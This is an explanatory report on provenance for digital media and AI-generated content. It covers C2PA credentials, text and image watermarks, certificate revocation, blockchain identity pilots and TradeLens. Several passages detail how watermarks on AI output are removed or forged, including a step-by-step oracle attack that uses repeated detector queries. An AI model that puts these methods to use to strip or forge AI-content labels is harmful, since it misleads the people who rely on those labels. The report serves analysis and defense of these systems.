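A watermark with a reference number avoids this search, but the checking program, or validator, has to look for the right company's watermark. According to IPTC, the standard currently requires validators to query every watermarking system on an approved list. IPTC describes a possible shortcut in which the publisher adds a second, open watermark, such as Adobe's TrustMark, that only identifies which company's system to query. Because anyone can read how an open watermark works, it is easy to remove and protects only against accidents.

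A recovered manifest describes the original picture, which may differ from the copy the reader sees. If someone crops the rescue workers out of the flood photo, the watermark may still lead to the newspaper's genuine manifest. IPTC suggests storing a thumbnail of the original so people can compare the two. C2PA doesn't allow a soft binding to replace a hard one, because a soft binding can suggest where a picture came from but can't show that nobody has changed it.

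### The arithmetic of a watermark

Some watermarks carry no reference number and only indicate that a particular system made the content. The standard example is a text watermark that University of Maryland researchers published in 2023. Before an AI model writes each token (a word or piece of a word), software uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then makes the model somewhat more likely to choose green tokens. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens in the text.

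A person who knows nothing about the lists will use green words about as often as chance predicts. The test measures how far a text departs from that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words, G is the number of green ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Suppose a text has 200 words, half the vocabulary is green, and the detector counts 130 green words. The count expected by chance is 100, so the text has 30 extra. The square root is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.1, which is how much the count typically varies by chance. So z is 30 divided by 7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than one human-written text in 50,000 would score that high.

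The test is much weaker for short texts. If 39 of 60 words are green, the share is still 65%, but z is only 2.3, which roughly one human text in 100 would reach by chance. Rewriting also weakens the test. If someone rephrases half of the 200-word text, the untouched half still has about 65 green words, but the other half falls to about 50, for a total of 115 and a z of 2.1. Young and colleagues note that paraphrasing weakens all text watermarks, and that all of them do worse on short passages.

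Even a strict threshold produces mistakes at a large scale. With a cutoff of z = 4, a platform that checked 100 million human-written texts of 200 words would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them.

Google's SynthID marks text using a knockout tournament instead of a fixed green list, as Google DeepMind explained in *Nature* in 2024. The model draws several candidate words using its ordinary probabilities. In each round, a secret key determines each candidate's score, and the higher score wins. The last candidate left goes into the text. The detector recalculates the scores and checks whether they are higher on average than chance would explain. The advantage over the green list is that Google can set up the tournament so that, averaged over many keys, each word is as likely as it would be without a watermark. Both methods need the model to have a real choice of words, so neither can mark a short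 factual answer that has only one natural wording.

SynthID's image watermark comes from a neural network, but the statistics are similar. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) used Meta's Pixel Seal, a similar watermark that hides 256 binary digits in a picture. Guessing would get about half of them right. They counted the watermark as present if the decoder recovered at least three-quarters. By the formula above, 192 correct digits out of 256 gives a z of 8, so a false alarm should be extremely rare as long as the decoder's errors are random.

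### What survives, and what an attacker can remove

This kind of watermark holds up well against ordinary handling. Nemecek and colleagues embedded it in 500 pictures, and the decoder recovered an average of 99.9% of the digits, or 99.8% after ordinary JPEG compression. They also cropped the pictures by 10% and, separately, simulated a screenshot by shrinking, compressing and enlarging them. The worst picture in these two tests kept about 90% of its digits, far above the threshold.

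A picture may be changed many times as it moves around the internet. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a signal's durability, the chance that a checker can still recover it after the changes likely to occur on its way to the viewer. If a watermark has a 90% chance of surviving each repost, and the reposts are independent, its durability after three of them is about 73%. This figure is more useful than the result of a single laboratory test, but to estimate it companies would have to measure how their users share pictures.

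People who want to remove a watermark usually can. In 2024, a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS invited teams to erase invisible watermarks without spoiling the pictures, and the winners removed about 96% of them. In 2025, two researchers at the University of Waterloo published an attack that works without access to the detector. After the attack, even watermarks that alter a picture's structure, which are supposed to be especially hard to remove, were detected at most 43% of the time.

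Designers can probably make watermarks harder to remove, but there is reason to doubt that they can prevent removal. An invisible watermark changes a picture so little that nobody notices, so there must be many other pictures that look just as good and don't contain it. A generative model can produce one of these by redrawing the original. Nemecek and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible watermarks. Young and colleagues expect skilled attackers to keep defeating the best watermarks, and say that legal requirements for marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" are technically infeasible.

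The opposite attack is to forge a watermark. An attacker can run a real picture through an AI editor to give it one, or may be able to copy one from another picture, as researchers have done with open-source watermarking tools. Young and colleagues rate signed manifests as resistant to forgery, but not watermarks on their own. They also warn that a public detector can help an attacker, who can keep changing a picture and checking it until the detector gives the result they want. They advise developers to add safeguards, such as several watermarks or separate keys, before making a detector public.

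When the manifest and the watermark are both gone, the only evidence left is the picture itself. Some programs try to recognize AI pictures from that alone. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's detectors are right about 95% of the time for known generators, provided nobody is trying to fool them. Off-the-shelf tools do much worse. In the figures that Jia and colleagues collected, one detector scored 89.6% overall but 64.3% on re-digitized pictures, such as photographs of a screen. Another fell from 79.4% to 1.4%. Such programs can help an investigator decide where to look, but they can't restore a lost record.

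### Sixty combinations

Manifests are precise but easily lost, so combining them with watermarks, which are durable though imprecise, seems an obvious solution. Young and colleagues examined how much this would help in a favorable hypothetical case, where a company generates a picture in its own secure data center, signs it there, adds a watermark, stores a fingerprint, and links all three in its databases. They then worked out what a checker might find after various errors and attacks.

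The manifest can be valid, fail to match the file or be missing. The watermark check and the fingerprint check have five possible results each, for instance that the watermark is readable but points to a manifest that no longer matches. Of all the ways to combine these results, the researchers identified 60 that could occur in practice. Only 20 of the 60 justify high confidence, meaning that the file is the one the company signed and nobody has changed its stated history. All 20 come down to one of two situations:

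- The file contains a valid manifest, and its hash matches the file.
- The manifest is missing from the file, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file.

Both situations depend on an exact hash. In the second, the watermark only locates the manifest, and a fingerprint never produces high confidence by itself. The second situation covers only files that have had their manifest removed but are otherwise unchanged. If a platform has re-encoded the picture, which is the usual reason for losing a manifest, the watermark may still lead to the stored manifest, but the hash won't match. The checker can then tell that the picture is probably related to the original and that something has changed, but not whether it is a smaller copy or a doctored one.

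The figure of 20 out of 60 counts types of result, and some types are far more common than others, so it does not mean that a checker will get a reliable answer for a third of all pictures. The researchers expect most files to show no manifest, watermark or fingerprint match until more people use credentials.

The researchers recommend that public tools consider showing only high-confidence results and leave the rest to investigators, who know how such signals can fail. This would prevent many false accusations, but it would also leave the public with no answer for most pictures that have passed through social media, even when a watermark had survived and led to the right manifest. A tool could instead show the stored thumbnail with a plain warning that this copy has changed. The researchers accept showing less certain results if the tool clearly separates them from reliable ones.

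### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A picture can also pass both checks even though its watermark and manifest conflict. Nemecek and colleagues call this an "Integrity Clash". For example, an AI system generates a picture and adds a watermark. Someone then passes the picture through a signing program, which attaches a valid manifest recording only that a person edited it. The standard doesn't require signers to declare that a picture began as AI output, so nobody has to break a signature or steal a key. The watermark stays in the pixels, but a program that reads manifests doesn't look for it.

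The researchers generated 500 pictures and prepared several versions of each. When they submitted the same picture to Content Credentials Verify, a public checking tool, it reported AI generation if the manifest was accurate and human editing if the manifest was false. In both cases, the tool warned that it didn't recognize the certificate, which the team had made itself. A forger using an ordinary approved program would not trigger that warning.

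Their remedy is to run both checks and compare the answers:

| Valid manifest? | AI watermark? | What the joint check concludes |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No evidence either way |
| No | Yes | Signs of AI, but no history |
| Yes | No | The manifest is the only evidence |
| Yes, and it declares AI | Yes | The two agree |
| Yes, but it doesn't mention AI | Yes | The two contradict each other |

The joint check sorted all 3,500 test images correctly, including contradictory ones that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through the simulated screenshot. This shows that the idea is workable and needs few resources, but a perfect score was likely under these conditions. The team knew which watermark to look for, and it survived every test. All the images came from an AI model, so the study included no genuine photographs with credentials.

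The check is most likely to cause trouble with genuine photographs, because a small AI edit can add a watermark to a real picture. If an older program then exports the picture with a manifest that doesn't mention AI, the joint check would put it in the last row, labeled "Authenticated Fake", although the scene is real. It would be fairer to report the contradiction and leave open whether the picture is fake.

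A complete manifest can settle many such cases. Young and colleagues suggest that checking tools use it to show a thumbnail of the original and mark the area that changed, so viewers can judge whether the edit mattered.

The joint check won't stop a determined forger, who can remove the watermark before signing the picture. A missing watermark wouldn't make anyone suspicious, because ordinary photographs have no AI watermark either, though Nemecek and colleagues argue that removing it leaves a visible gap in the evidence. The check is more likely to catch people who don't know the watermark is there, or software that drops the AI label by mistake.

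The researchers also suggest that the standard could require a signing program to check for existing watermarks before it issues a manifest. This seems the better option, because the program could add the missing statement before anyone sees the picture. It would work only for watermarks the program can read, and a detector such as SynthID's depends on a secret key that its owner has to protect.

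## Who holds the keys and what happens when they fail

Google can protect SynthID's key with locked data centers and a security team, but in the blockchain identity pilots, ordinary people had to protect their own keys, usually on a phone.

### An identity without an account

Someone who logs in everywhere with a Google account is locked out if Google closes it. The pilots wanted to replace such accounts with decentralized identifiers, names that people can create without anyone's permission. Each one consists of the letters "did", a code for the system where software can look it up (such as "ion" for Microsoft's Bitcoin-based system) and a long string of characters. The lookup returns a short document listing the owner's public keys. The W3C made the format a web standard in 2022, over objections from Apple, Google and Mozilla.

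For a diploma, the process works roughly like this:

1. The graduate's wallet, an app on a phone, generates a pair of keys and creates an identifier that leads to the public one.
2. The university acts as the issuer. It checks who the graduate is and signs a credential that contains the identifier and the degree.
3. The employer acts as the verifier and sends the wallet a random number. The wallet signs the number and returns it with the credential, which shows that the sender holds the matching private key.
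4. The employer's software looks up the university's public key, checks the signature on the credential and checks that the university hasn't withdrawn it.

Nobody has to phone the registrar, and the university doesn't learn where its graduates apply for jobs, which is an advantage over a central login.

If a graduate loses the phone holding the only copy of the private key, the wallet can't respond in step 3, and no company can reset the key like a forgotten password. A thief who copies the key can produce signatures that are just as valid as the owner's. Bitcoin owners have a strong financial reason to look after their keys, yet the analysis firm Chainalysis estimated in 2020 that about a fifth of all bitcoins were probably lost, because nobody had moved them in at least five years. A graduate who opens a wallet once every few years is unlikely to be more careful.

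The usual backup is a list of 12 or 24 words from which a wallet can recompute the key. Each extra copy of the list makes loss less likely but theft more likely. To avoid this tradeoff, an early design for uPort, ConsenSys's wallet, let users name friends who could together move the identity to a new key.

Suppose the owner picks five friends and any three of them can approve a new key. If each friend has a 20% chance of being unreachable, the owner gets locked out about 6% of the time. If a thief has a 10% chance of fooling each friend, the thief succeeds a little under 1% of the time. With only one friend, those figures would be 20% and 10%. These calculations assume that the friends fail independently, but a thief whose story fools one friend probably has a better chance with the next.

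ION gave each identifier a key for everyday changes and a separate recovery key. The wallet published only a hash of the next key of each kind. To make a change, it revealed the public key that matched the hash, signed the change and published a hash of the following key. The order of transactions on Bitcoin determined which change came first. An owner who lost the everyday key could use the recovery key to replace it. If the owner lost both, nobody could restore access, and a thief who got the recovery key could lock the owner out permanently.

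### How central parties came back

Residents of Zug could create an identity in the uPort app themselves, but the city accepted it only after they had gone to the records office in person. Blockchange's *Part 4*, a chapter of lessons from blockchain projects for social change, describes how civil servants there compared the new identity with existing government files. This check established who the resident was, so someone who lost their phone could presumably have gone back to the same office and started again.

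A trial vote in 2018 drew only a few dozen people. ConsenSys later replaced uPort with two products, one for organizations and the other a toolkit for developers, so neither directly replaced the residents' app.

MIT gave graduates an app that held their keys and anchored their diplomas to Bitcoin. Blockchange attributes the diplomas' use largely to the fact that the registrar's office, which already dealt with every student, handed them out. The chapter made two predictions that have held up well: identity systems without intermediaries would not reach critical mass for some time, and new intermediaries would appear to settle cases that software couldn't.

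Sovrin had a central party from the beginning. Anyone could read its ledger, but the Sovrin Foundation approved the organizations that ran the computers. The ledger stored issuers' identifiers and public keys, while the credentials stayed in people's wallets. If a network like this shuts down, people still have their credentials, but verifiers can't look up the issuers' keys to check them. Issuers then have to move to another network and sign every credential again.

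Microsoft's replacement for ION has the simplest recovery method. An organization that loses its key puts a new one on its website, and one that loses control of the website can complain to the company that registered its address. Recovery works because someone has the authority to approve it, but a hacker or a corrupt employee may be able to use that authority too.

Lost keys probably didn't end any of these projects. A shortage of users and money seems the likelier cause, and few people used the wallets long enough to show how often they would lose their keys.

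### From issue to expiry

Content Credentials mostly avoid this problem because companies hold the keys, or build them into products, and certificate authorities vouch for them. A company whose product has passed C2PA's checks applies for a certificate from an authority on the C2PA trust list, which every conforming validator has to accept. Goedecke counted just 26 certificates on the list. Validators may also use other lists and let users keep a private "address book" of signers they trust.

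Before the official list existed, checking tools relied on an interim one, which C2PA froze on January 1, 2026. IPTC maintains a separate list for the certificates used for news publishers' identity assertions.

When a program signs a picture, the full procedure has four steps:

1. The program asks the authority's server whether its own certificate is still good, and keeps the server's signed answer.
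2. It signs the claim.
3. It sends a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority, which adds the current time, signs the result and sends it back.
4. It stores the time stamp next to the signature.

The time stamp keeps a signature valid after the certificate expires. Under version 2.3 of the standard, if a signature has no time stamp, the validator checks the certificate against the current time. A picture signed with a certificate that expires in 2027 therefore fails in 2030, even if nobody has changed the file.

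*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* shows a picture from a pilot by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. The white paper attributes such failures partly to expired certificates. American law requires officials to keep federal election records for 22 months, so a credential that lasts 12 months is of little use for those records.

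A camera without an internet connection can't reach a time-stamping service. Since version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, released in May 2025, a newsroom can add the time stamp later in an "update manifest" without changing the picture. This solves the problem of expiring certificates but shows only that the picture existed when the newsroom got it. Google's Pixel 10 can produce trusted time stamps on the phone without a connection.

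Time-stamping authorities can also lose control of their keys. A thief who had both a signing key and a time-stamping key could make a fake today and date it to last year. C2PA keeps a separate trust list for these authorities.

### Withdrawing a certificate

A certificate is a signed file, and no authority can edit the copies already inside thousands of photos. APNIC (2026) explains that a web authority instead publishes a signed notice that the certificate is no longer valid, and can't withdraw that notice. A program that doesn't check for the notice will keep accepting the certificate.

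A program commonly checks whether a certificate has been revoked either by downloading the authority's whole list of revoked certificates or by asking the authority's server about that one certificate. C2PA's standard uses the second method, known as OCSP, and forbids signing programs from using lists, on the grounds that downloading a full list from every authority takes time. That reason is weak for now, because a list of 100,000 serial numbers at 20 bytes each takes up two megabytes, less than many photos. It would become stronger if more phones used a new certificate for every picture, as the Pixel 10 does, because revoking one phone's certificates could then add thousands of entries.

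The individual query compromises the reader's privacy. If a reader's software asks about the certificate on a dissident's video, the authority learns that somebody at the reader's internet address has the video open. In the four-step procedure, the signer avoids this by asking in advance and attaching the answer.

But an attached answer reflects only what the authority knew when it gave the answer. If a forger signed a fake on August 30, before anyone knew of a flaw, the attached answer would correctly report a good certificate, and it would still do so ten years later. A verifier has to query the authority again to find out what it has learned since.

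Validators don't have to make a fresh query to check for revocation. Version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026) lists a "skipped" query as an informational result rather than a failure. A manifest counts as valid unless the check returns "revoked", so a validator that never checks can still call it valid.

The standard also requires validators to check whether the certificate had been revoked at the time of signing. C2PA's reason is that people should be able to validate manifests indefinitely, even if the credentials behind them later expire or are revoked. This is sensible when a camera maker retires an old key that nobody misused, but signatures from Nikon's Z6 III were suspect from the first day, so the authority would have to backdate the revocation to then.

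Stopping new forgeries was also difficult. According to PetaPixel, Nikon's suspension prevented photographers from loading new certificates but left the old ones working. A camera lost its certificate only when its owner next connected it to Nikon's cloud service, so an honest photographer who synced would lose the feature, while a forger could keep it by staying offline. heise online's *Photo news* reports that Nikon also switched off signature checking on its own website for every Nikon model, while other sites continued to accept the fakes. According to the column, actual harm was probably small because so few people used the system, and C2PA had probably not planned for a global recall.

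If the certificates can't be revoked one by one, C2PA can drop the authority that issued them from the trust list. According to its guidance, every signature made with that authority's certificates would then fail validation, including those on honest pictures from other companies. Under version 2.3, the trust list can instead give the authority an end date, and validators go on accepting signatures with earlier time stamps.

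### Keys in data centers and keys in cameras

Camera makers lost signing keys to attackers long before C2PA. Canon sold a system meant to prove that a photo was unaltered, but in 2010 the Russian security company ElcomSoft extracted the key from Canon cameras and made fakes that passed Canon's check. In 2011 it extracted a signing key from a Nikon camera.

A company that signs pictures in a data center can keep the key in a hardware security module, a sealed machine that signs on request and never releases it. The company wants to protect the key, its staff can log every request, and an outsider has to break in over the network to reach it.

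The attacker may be the camera's owner, who can work on it for months, opening the case, feeding false signals into the circuits, or cutting the power at the right moment to make a chip skip a check. The manufacturer can't see any of this. A security chip makes the attack much more expensive, and a different key in every camera limits the damage from each successful attack to that camera, but breaking into one camera is enough for a patient attacker.

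The special hardware that Young and colleagues want in cameras is a secure enclave, a protected area of a chip that the rest of the device can't read or alter. An enclave only prevents the key from being copied. Horshack never extracted Nikon's key, because he could get the camera to sign his pug picture with it. C2PA calls this misuse of a claim generator and recommends that signing programs reject unexpected types of statements.

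A signing service in a data center has a similar weakness, because it has no record of the scene and can only certify the file that somebody sent it. The exception is an AI company that generates and signs the picture in the same data center. Content Credentials are therefore most dependable for AI-generated pictures, although they were originally meant for news photographs, which depend on a key in the photographer's camera.

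### The conformance program

To address uneven security, C2PA runs a conformance program that vets products before their makers can get certificates under the official trust list. Kaye and Dixon (2025) write in *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* that the program opened in June 2025, while C2PA says it launched in late 2025.

The program assigns security levels so that a certificate can show how well the product protects its key. According to Young and colleagues, it has defined and enforced these levels since version 2.3 of the standard. Google says the Pixel 10 reached Assurance Level 2, the highest level defined when the phone came out. The Microsoft researchers also want checking tools to show the difference, so that readers trust a lightly protected device less than a well-protected one. They leave open how a small icon could show this, and few readers are likely to know what an assurance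 level is.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* is much more critical. It reports that C2PA certifies products based mostly on what their makers report, without examining how they work or reading their source code, and that the program sets no security requirements for validators. If that is right, the levels record companies' claims about themselves, which may be accurate. A hands-on test might have caught the Nikon flaw, and heise online suggested that camera makers check one another's firmware before release, even if this delays new models.

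### The Maryland analysis

The white paper summarizes a longer study with the same title by Enis Golaszewski, Neal Krawetz, Alan Sherman and eight colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. They released it in April 2026 and revised it in June. It examines version 2.2 of the standard, version 0.1 of the conformance program and a selection of validators. They describe it as the first analysis of C2PA's core protocols to use formal methods, which are mathematical proof techniques that software can apply.

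The team used a program called CPSA, which assumes an attacker who can read, block and alter every message but can't break the cryptography. CPSA starts from one party's view, such as that of a validator that has just accepted a file, and works out every essentially different way that could have happened. If the attacker can bring about an outcome the designers meant to rule out, the protocol has a security flaw.

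The team measured C2PA against five goals:

| Goal | What it requires | Did C2PA claim it? | Main problem found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators detect changes to the credentials | Yes | Validators accept revoked certificates |
| Weak file integrity | Validators detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers | Yes | Validators accept revoked certificates |
| Timestamp agreement | The signer and the validator have the same time | No | Attackers can replace the time stamp |
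| Validator consistency | Validators with the same rules and trust lists agree | No | Some contradict one another |
| Strong file integrity | Validators detect any change to the file | No | The hash can skip some parts |

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* concludes that C2PA meets none of the five goals. Accepting revoked certificates defeats all of them, because someone with a compromised key can sign whatever they like. An attacker who lacks such a key still can't change a signed camera model or the hashed part of a picture without breaking the signature. C2PA also never promised the last three goals.

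An attacker can replace a photograph's time stamp without stealing a key. The stamp covers the signature, so the signing program can get it only after signing, and nothing in the signed data refers to it. If they replace the March stamp on a photograph of a flood with a June one, and the town flooded again in June, the photograph appears to show the second flood. If the certificate expired in April, the June stamp makes the genuine photograph fail validation.

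The team proposes including a time stamp among the signed assertions. The program would fetch it before signing, as Apple's phones fetch a time token before taking a photo. Removing that stamp would break the signature, and if an attacker added a June stamp on the outside, the March stamp would remain on the inside. The repair looks sound and requires one more request to a time server.

### The revoked picture that still passed

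Horshack's Nikon picture gave the team a good test of revocation because it is a known fake and Nikon revoked its certificate. More than six months later, Adobe's Inspect tool showed the picture's signature as valid and Verifieddit, another conforming validator, showed it as invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

The white paper dates Nikon's revocation to November 2025, but press reports point to September. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) carried the suspension notice on September 5. By September 22, PetaPixel had Nikon's email telling users that it would invalidate their certificates. PetaPixel also reported that Horshack's pictures already failed when someone forced a checking tool to look for revocation. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability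 exposed* also describes the email. The white paper's wording fits September better, since November was less than six months before its publication on April 23. Nikon may have finished part of the process in November. The finding holds on either date, though it is slightly worse if the revocation happened in September.

Two honest validators can disagree because they follow different versions of the standard, or because one checks for revocation and the other doesn't. They may also use different lists of trusted authorities, since each toolmaker decides whether to support authorities beyond the official list (Quinn, 2025, slides for IPTC). The goal of consistency covers only validators with the same version and lists, so a disagreement caused by different lists isn't a failure by the team's definition, though that won't matter to a reader who gets two answers.

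Disagreement between tools also helps forgers, because someone with a fake can try it in every public tool and send people a link to one that accepts it.

### What C2PA and IPTC answer

IPTC's July 2026 guide for publishers includes the question "Can C2PA metadata be hacked?" but doesn't mention the Maryland study. IPTC answers that Content Credentials use the same kind of cryptography as internet banking, that NIST and the intelligence agencies of five English-speaking countries have reviewed the underlying technology, and that the trust list and conformance program provide further assurance.

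Most of this doesn't address the criticism. The Maryland team calls the cryptography "battle tested" but objects to how C2PA assembled it, and reviewing the technology in general is no substitute for testing the protocol. One member of the team, Edward Zieglar, also works at the US National Security Agency, which belongs to the group of agencies that IPTC mentions. IPTC's claim that secure time stamps have dealt with early flaws also seems too strong. Version 2.3 still has instructions for validators when there is no time stamp, and making stamps compulsory wouldn't stop anyone from replacing one with another.

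C2PA's nearest equivalent to a reply came before the paper. In February 2026, C2PA (2026) announced version 2.3 and said it had updated how it validates data and detects tampering. The version's change list gives a few specifics:

- A signing program can now declare which version of the standard it followed. The Maryland team had named missing version numbers as one cause of contradictory results.
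- A program that checks an earlier manifest can record which trust list it used.
- The text on handling answers about revocation is clearer.

These are useful, but the version declaration is optional. Fresh revocation checks are also optional, and the team reports that version 2.4 did not change that. C2PA has reasons for some of its choices, especially privacy, and the team's remedies would have drawbacks. Compulsory online checks, for example, would slow validators down and would not work without a network connection.

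It seems reasonable for a newsroom to rely on Content Credentials to detect ordinary tampering with a file from a known partner, but not to treat a green tick from one website as evidence in court.

### Who may hold a watermark key

A signer can publish its public key without giving anyone else the power to sign. With most watermarks, however, the detector needs the same secret that the encoder used. In the text method with green and red word lists, a newspaper that wanted to run its own checks would need the key that generates the lists. Anyone there with the key could then write a text full of green words and attribute it to the AI company, or replace green words in the company's AI-generated text until the watermark disappeared.

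Developers therefore tend to keep the key and answer questions through a website. This makes one company the judge of its own output, and it creates the risk that Young and colleagues call an oracle attack. (Here the "oracle" is the detector, which answers any question put to it.) One way to carry it out is as follows:

1. The attacker takes a marked picture and blurs a copy until the detector no longer finds the mark.
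2. The attacker mixes the two half and half and submits the result.
3. If the detector finds the mark, the attacker moves halfway towards the blurred copy. If it doesn't, the attacker moves halfway back towards the original.

Each query halves the remaining distance, so 20 queries locate the point where the mark disappears to within about one part in a million. The attacker then has the sharpest mixture that passes as unmarked, and can look for less visible changes near that point. The company can slow this down by limiting queries per user and by giving a plain yes or no instead of a score, since an attacker can use a score to tell whether each small change helped.

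Secrecy also makes a common standard harder to create. Google has published the method and code of SynthID's text watermark, which depends on keys that each user of the code keeps secret. IPTC therefore goes too far when it concludes from the weakness of open watermarks that an open standard for durable ones is impossible. Separating a public method from secret keys is harder for image watermarks, because the encoder and decoder are neural networks and publishing the decoder gives away most of what an attacker needs.

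Cryptographers have tried to build watermarks with a public key for detection and a private one for marking. In 2023, Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues proposed a method for text. The AI model writes a passage, and the software hashes it and signs the hash with the private key. It then hides the signature's binary digits in the words that follow. For each digit, the model keeps drawing the next few words until their hash begins with that digit. Anyone can read the hidden digits back and check the signature with the public key, but nobody can forge the mark without the private key.

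A compact signature takes 300 digits or more, so at one digit for every five words the method needs about 1,500 words of text. It is also more fragile than an ordinary green-list watermark, which can survive a good deal of editing because its detector only counts green-list words. The signature must be recovered exactly, and error-correcting codes can repair only a limited number of errors.

Pictures are even harder to watermark. In 2025 Fairoze and another group, including researchers from Google DeepMind, looked for an image watermark that anyone could check, no one could forge, and would survive ordinary changes. They proved that such a scheme can exist in principle but found that nobody could yet build some of its parts, including software that reliably recognizes when two pictures look the same to a person, even when an attacker is trying to fool it.

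Even a perfect public-key watermark would solve only the forgery problem. Removing marks would probably get easier, because an attacker could run the public detector millions of times at home with no company counting the queries. Developers have to choose whether forgery or removal matters more. A mark labeling an image as AI-made does the most harm when someone forges it onto a real photograph, which seems a fair argument for public keys, at least for pictures that might end up as evidence.

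### How the web learned to police certificates

Websites had the same trouble with revocation, and for years browsers' checks did little good. Browsers asked an authority whether a site's certificate had been revoked and, if no answer came, opened the site anyway. An attacker who could impersonate a site could usually block the answer too. Adam Langley of Google compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", and Chrome stopped making most of these queries in 2012.

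Pressure from browser makers achieved more. After the 2011 break-in at DigiNotar, they removed the Dutch authority from their lists, and it went bankrupt within weeks. Google and Mozilla phased out trust in Symantec's certificates in 2017 and 2018 after finding that the company had issued some improperly, and in 2024 they announced that they would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust. Each time, thousands of websites had to find another authority, but the browser makers could set a deadline and enforce it.

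The technical side took even longer. Let's Encrypt, the largest web certificate authority, shut down its server for queries about individual certificates in August 2025, partly because the queries showed which sites people visited. It now publishes revocation lists instead. Firefox downloads a compressed summary of such lists and checks certificates on the user's own computer, so the authorities don't learn which sites the user visits. The web has thus moved from the method C2PA chose towards the one it forbids. C2PA could adopt the same approach, which would answer the privacy objection to compulsory checks. The Maryland team recommends checks of this general kind.

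The web also limits the damage from stolen keys by using short-lived certificates, a remedy that C2PA can only partly copy. Browser makers and certificate authorities have agreed to cut the maximum life of a web certificate in stages to 47 days by 2029, so a stolen key soon becomes useless even if nobody revokes its certificate. A website can keep renewing its certificate, but a photographer signs a picture once, and people may want to check it in 30 years. Short-lived certificates therefore work for pictures only if each signature has a time stamp that nobody can replace.

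Chrome could discipline certificate authorities because a website whose certificate Chrome rejects quickly loses most of its visitors. On most websites, a news photo that fails a C2PA check looks the same as one that nobody checked.

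## Why companies and platforms did or did not join

Google could push the web's certificate authorities to improve their practices because nearly every website needs Chrome's visitors. Nobody in container shipping had that kind of power. Maersk was the world's largest carrier in 2018, but it moved less than a fifth of the containers. When Maersk and IBM launched TradeLens that year, they needed Maersk's competitors to join voluntarily.

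### A platform that belonged to a competitor

More than 40 organizations can exchange documents about a single shipment, including the exporter, truckers, ports, banks and customs offices. Most keep their own records and pass them on by email, fax or paper. *Managing a blockchain-based platform ecosystem for industry-wide adoption* (Jovanovic, Kostić and colleagues, 2022) draws on 24 interviews from 2018 to 2021. In one, a manager at the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev said some customs offices accept stamps only in black ink. If a clerk uses blue, they seize the container, and it sits in the port at $150 a day until a new bill of lading arrives by post. (A bill of lading is the carrier's receipt for the cargo, and traditionally whoever holds the original can claim the goods.) On TradeLens, each organization would publish its information once, and everyone with a right to see it would get it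 at the same time.

In January 2018 the partners planned a new company, 51% owned by Maersk and 49% by IBM (Hackett, 2018, *IBM and Maersk Are Creating a New Blockchain Company*). Ports, freight forwarders and customs authorities signed up quickly, and Lloyd's List's *Maersk and IBM launch blockchain product* counted 94 partners. But by October the only other carrier to join was Pacific International Lines, the 17th largest in the world, according to CoinDesk's *IBM and Maersk Struggle to Sign Partners to Shipping Blockchain* (2018). The heads of two much bigger carriers, CMA CGM and Hapag-Lloyd, publicly dismissed the platform as unusable. Marvin Erdly, who ran TradeLens at IBM, said, "Without that network, we don't have a product."

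Lars Jensen, who headed the Copenhagen consultancy SeaIntelligence, told CoinDesk that at a shipping conference that April, the other carriers asked who would own the intellectual property, and the answer was Maersk and IBM. The carriers had reason to worry, because their bookings reveal who their customers are, what they ship and how often, which a rival could use to lure those customers away. A shared ledger stops members from secretly changing old entries, but the carriers were more afraid that Maersk might read their data.

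Shared ownership has its own problems. Seven large carriers had founded INTTRA, an online booking portal, as a joint venture in 2000. Jensen warned that if many carriers get a veto, the project stalls as soon as some of them are satisfied, while a project run by Maersk and IBM can move fast but alienates everyone else. IBM and Maersk had chosen speed, and spent the next two years giving up some of their control:

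- They dropped the joint venture and called the arrangement a collaboration, although each kept full rights to the intellectual property.
- Maersk put its side of the work into a subsidiary, GTD Solution, with separate staff and systems, which was to treat Maersk like any other customer.
- A customer advisory board gave members a voice on data standards and future features. A Maersk manager said it was a response to people asking why they should join "something that IBM has built for Maersk".
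- Carriers could run their own validators, which TradeLens called trust anchors.
- Each carrier got a separate channel, so its rivals couldn't read its customers' data. The ledger held only hashes of sensitive documents.

According to *Beyond Task-technology Fit* (Prockl, Roeck and colleagues, 2022), Maersk also offered its competitors a share of the future business. These concessions persuaded competitors to join. IBM announced in May 2019 that CMA CGM and MSC, two of the largest carriers, intended to join, which would bring in data on almost half of the world's container cargo. They finished connecting their systems in October 2020. Hapag-Lloyd and the Singapore-based Ocean Network Express (ONE) followed in June 2021. According to IBM's *Hapag-Lloyd and Ocean Network Express Complete TradeLens Integration* (2021), the platform then had more than 300 member organizations, including five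 of the six largest carriers, and connections to two-thirds of the world's container freight.

### Why it closed with most of the big carriers on board

On November 29, 2022, Maersk said it would shut down TradeLens by the end of March 2023 (Gronholt-Pedersen, 2022, *Maersk, IBM Discontinue Shipping Blockchain Platform*). The Maritime Executive's *Maersk and IBM Abandon Blockchain TradeLens Platform* (2022) quotes Maersk's Rotem Hershko as saying that "the need for full global industry collaboration has not been achieved". This reason is surprising because most of Maersk's big rivals had joined the platform.

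TradeLens seems to have grown mainly in tracking, which customers could already get elsewhere, rather than in paperwork. By the end, it had handled over 70 million containers, almost four billion events such as "loaded on ship", and more than 36 million documents, according to the research firm ISG. That is about 57 events per container but only one document for every two containers. The ratio of documents to containers had barely changed since June 2021, when IBM reported 20 million documents for 42 million shipments. One bill of lading can cover several containers, so these ratios understate how much paperwork the platform handled. Prockl and colleagues point out that carriers and forwarders already offered a good deal of tracking, and that the larger gain would come from improving the administration that delays containers.

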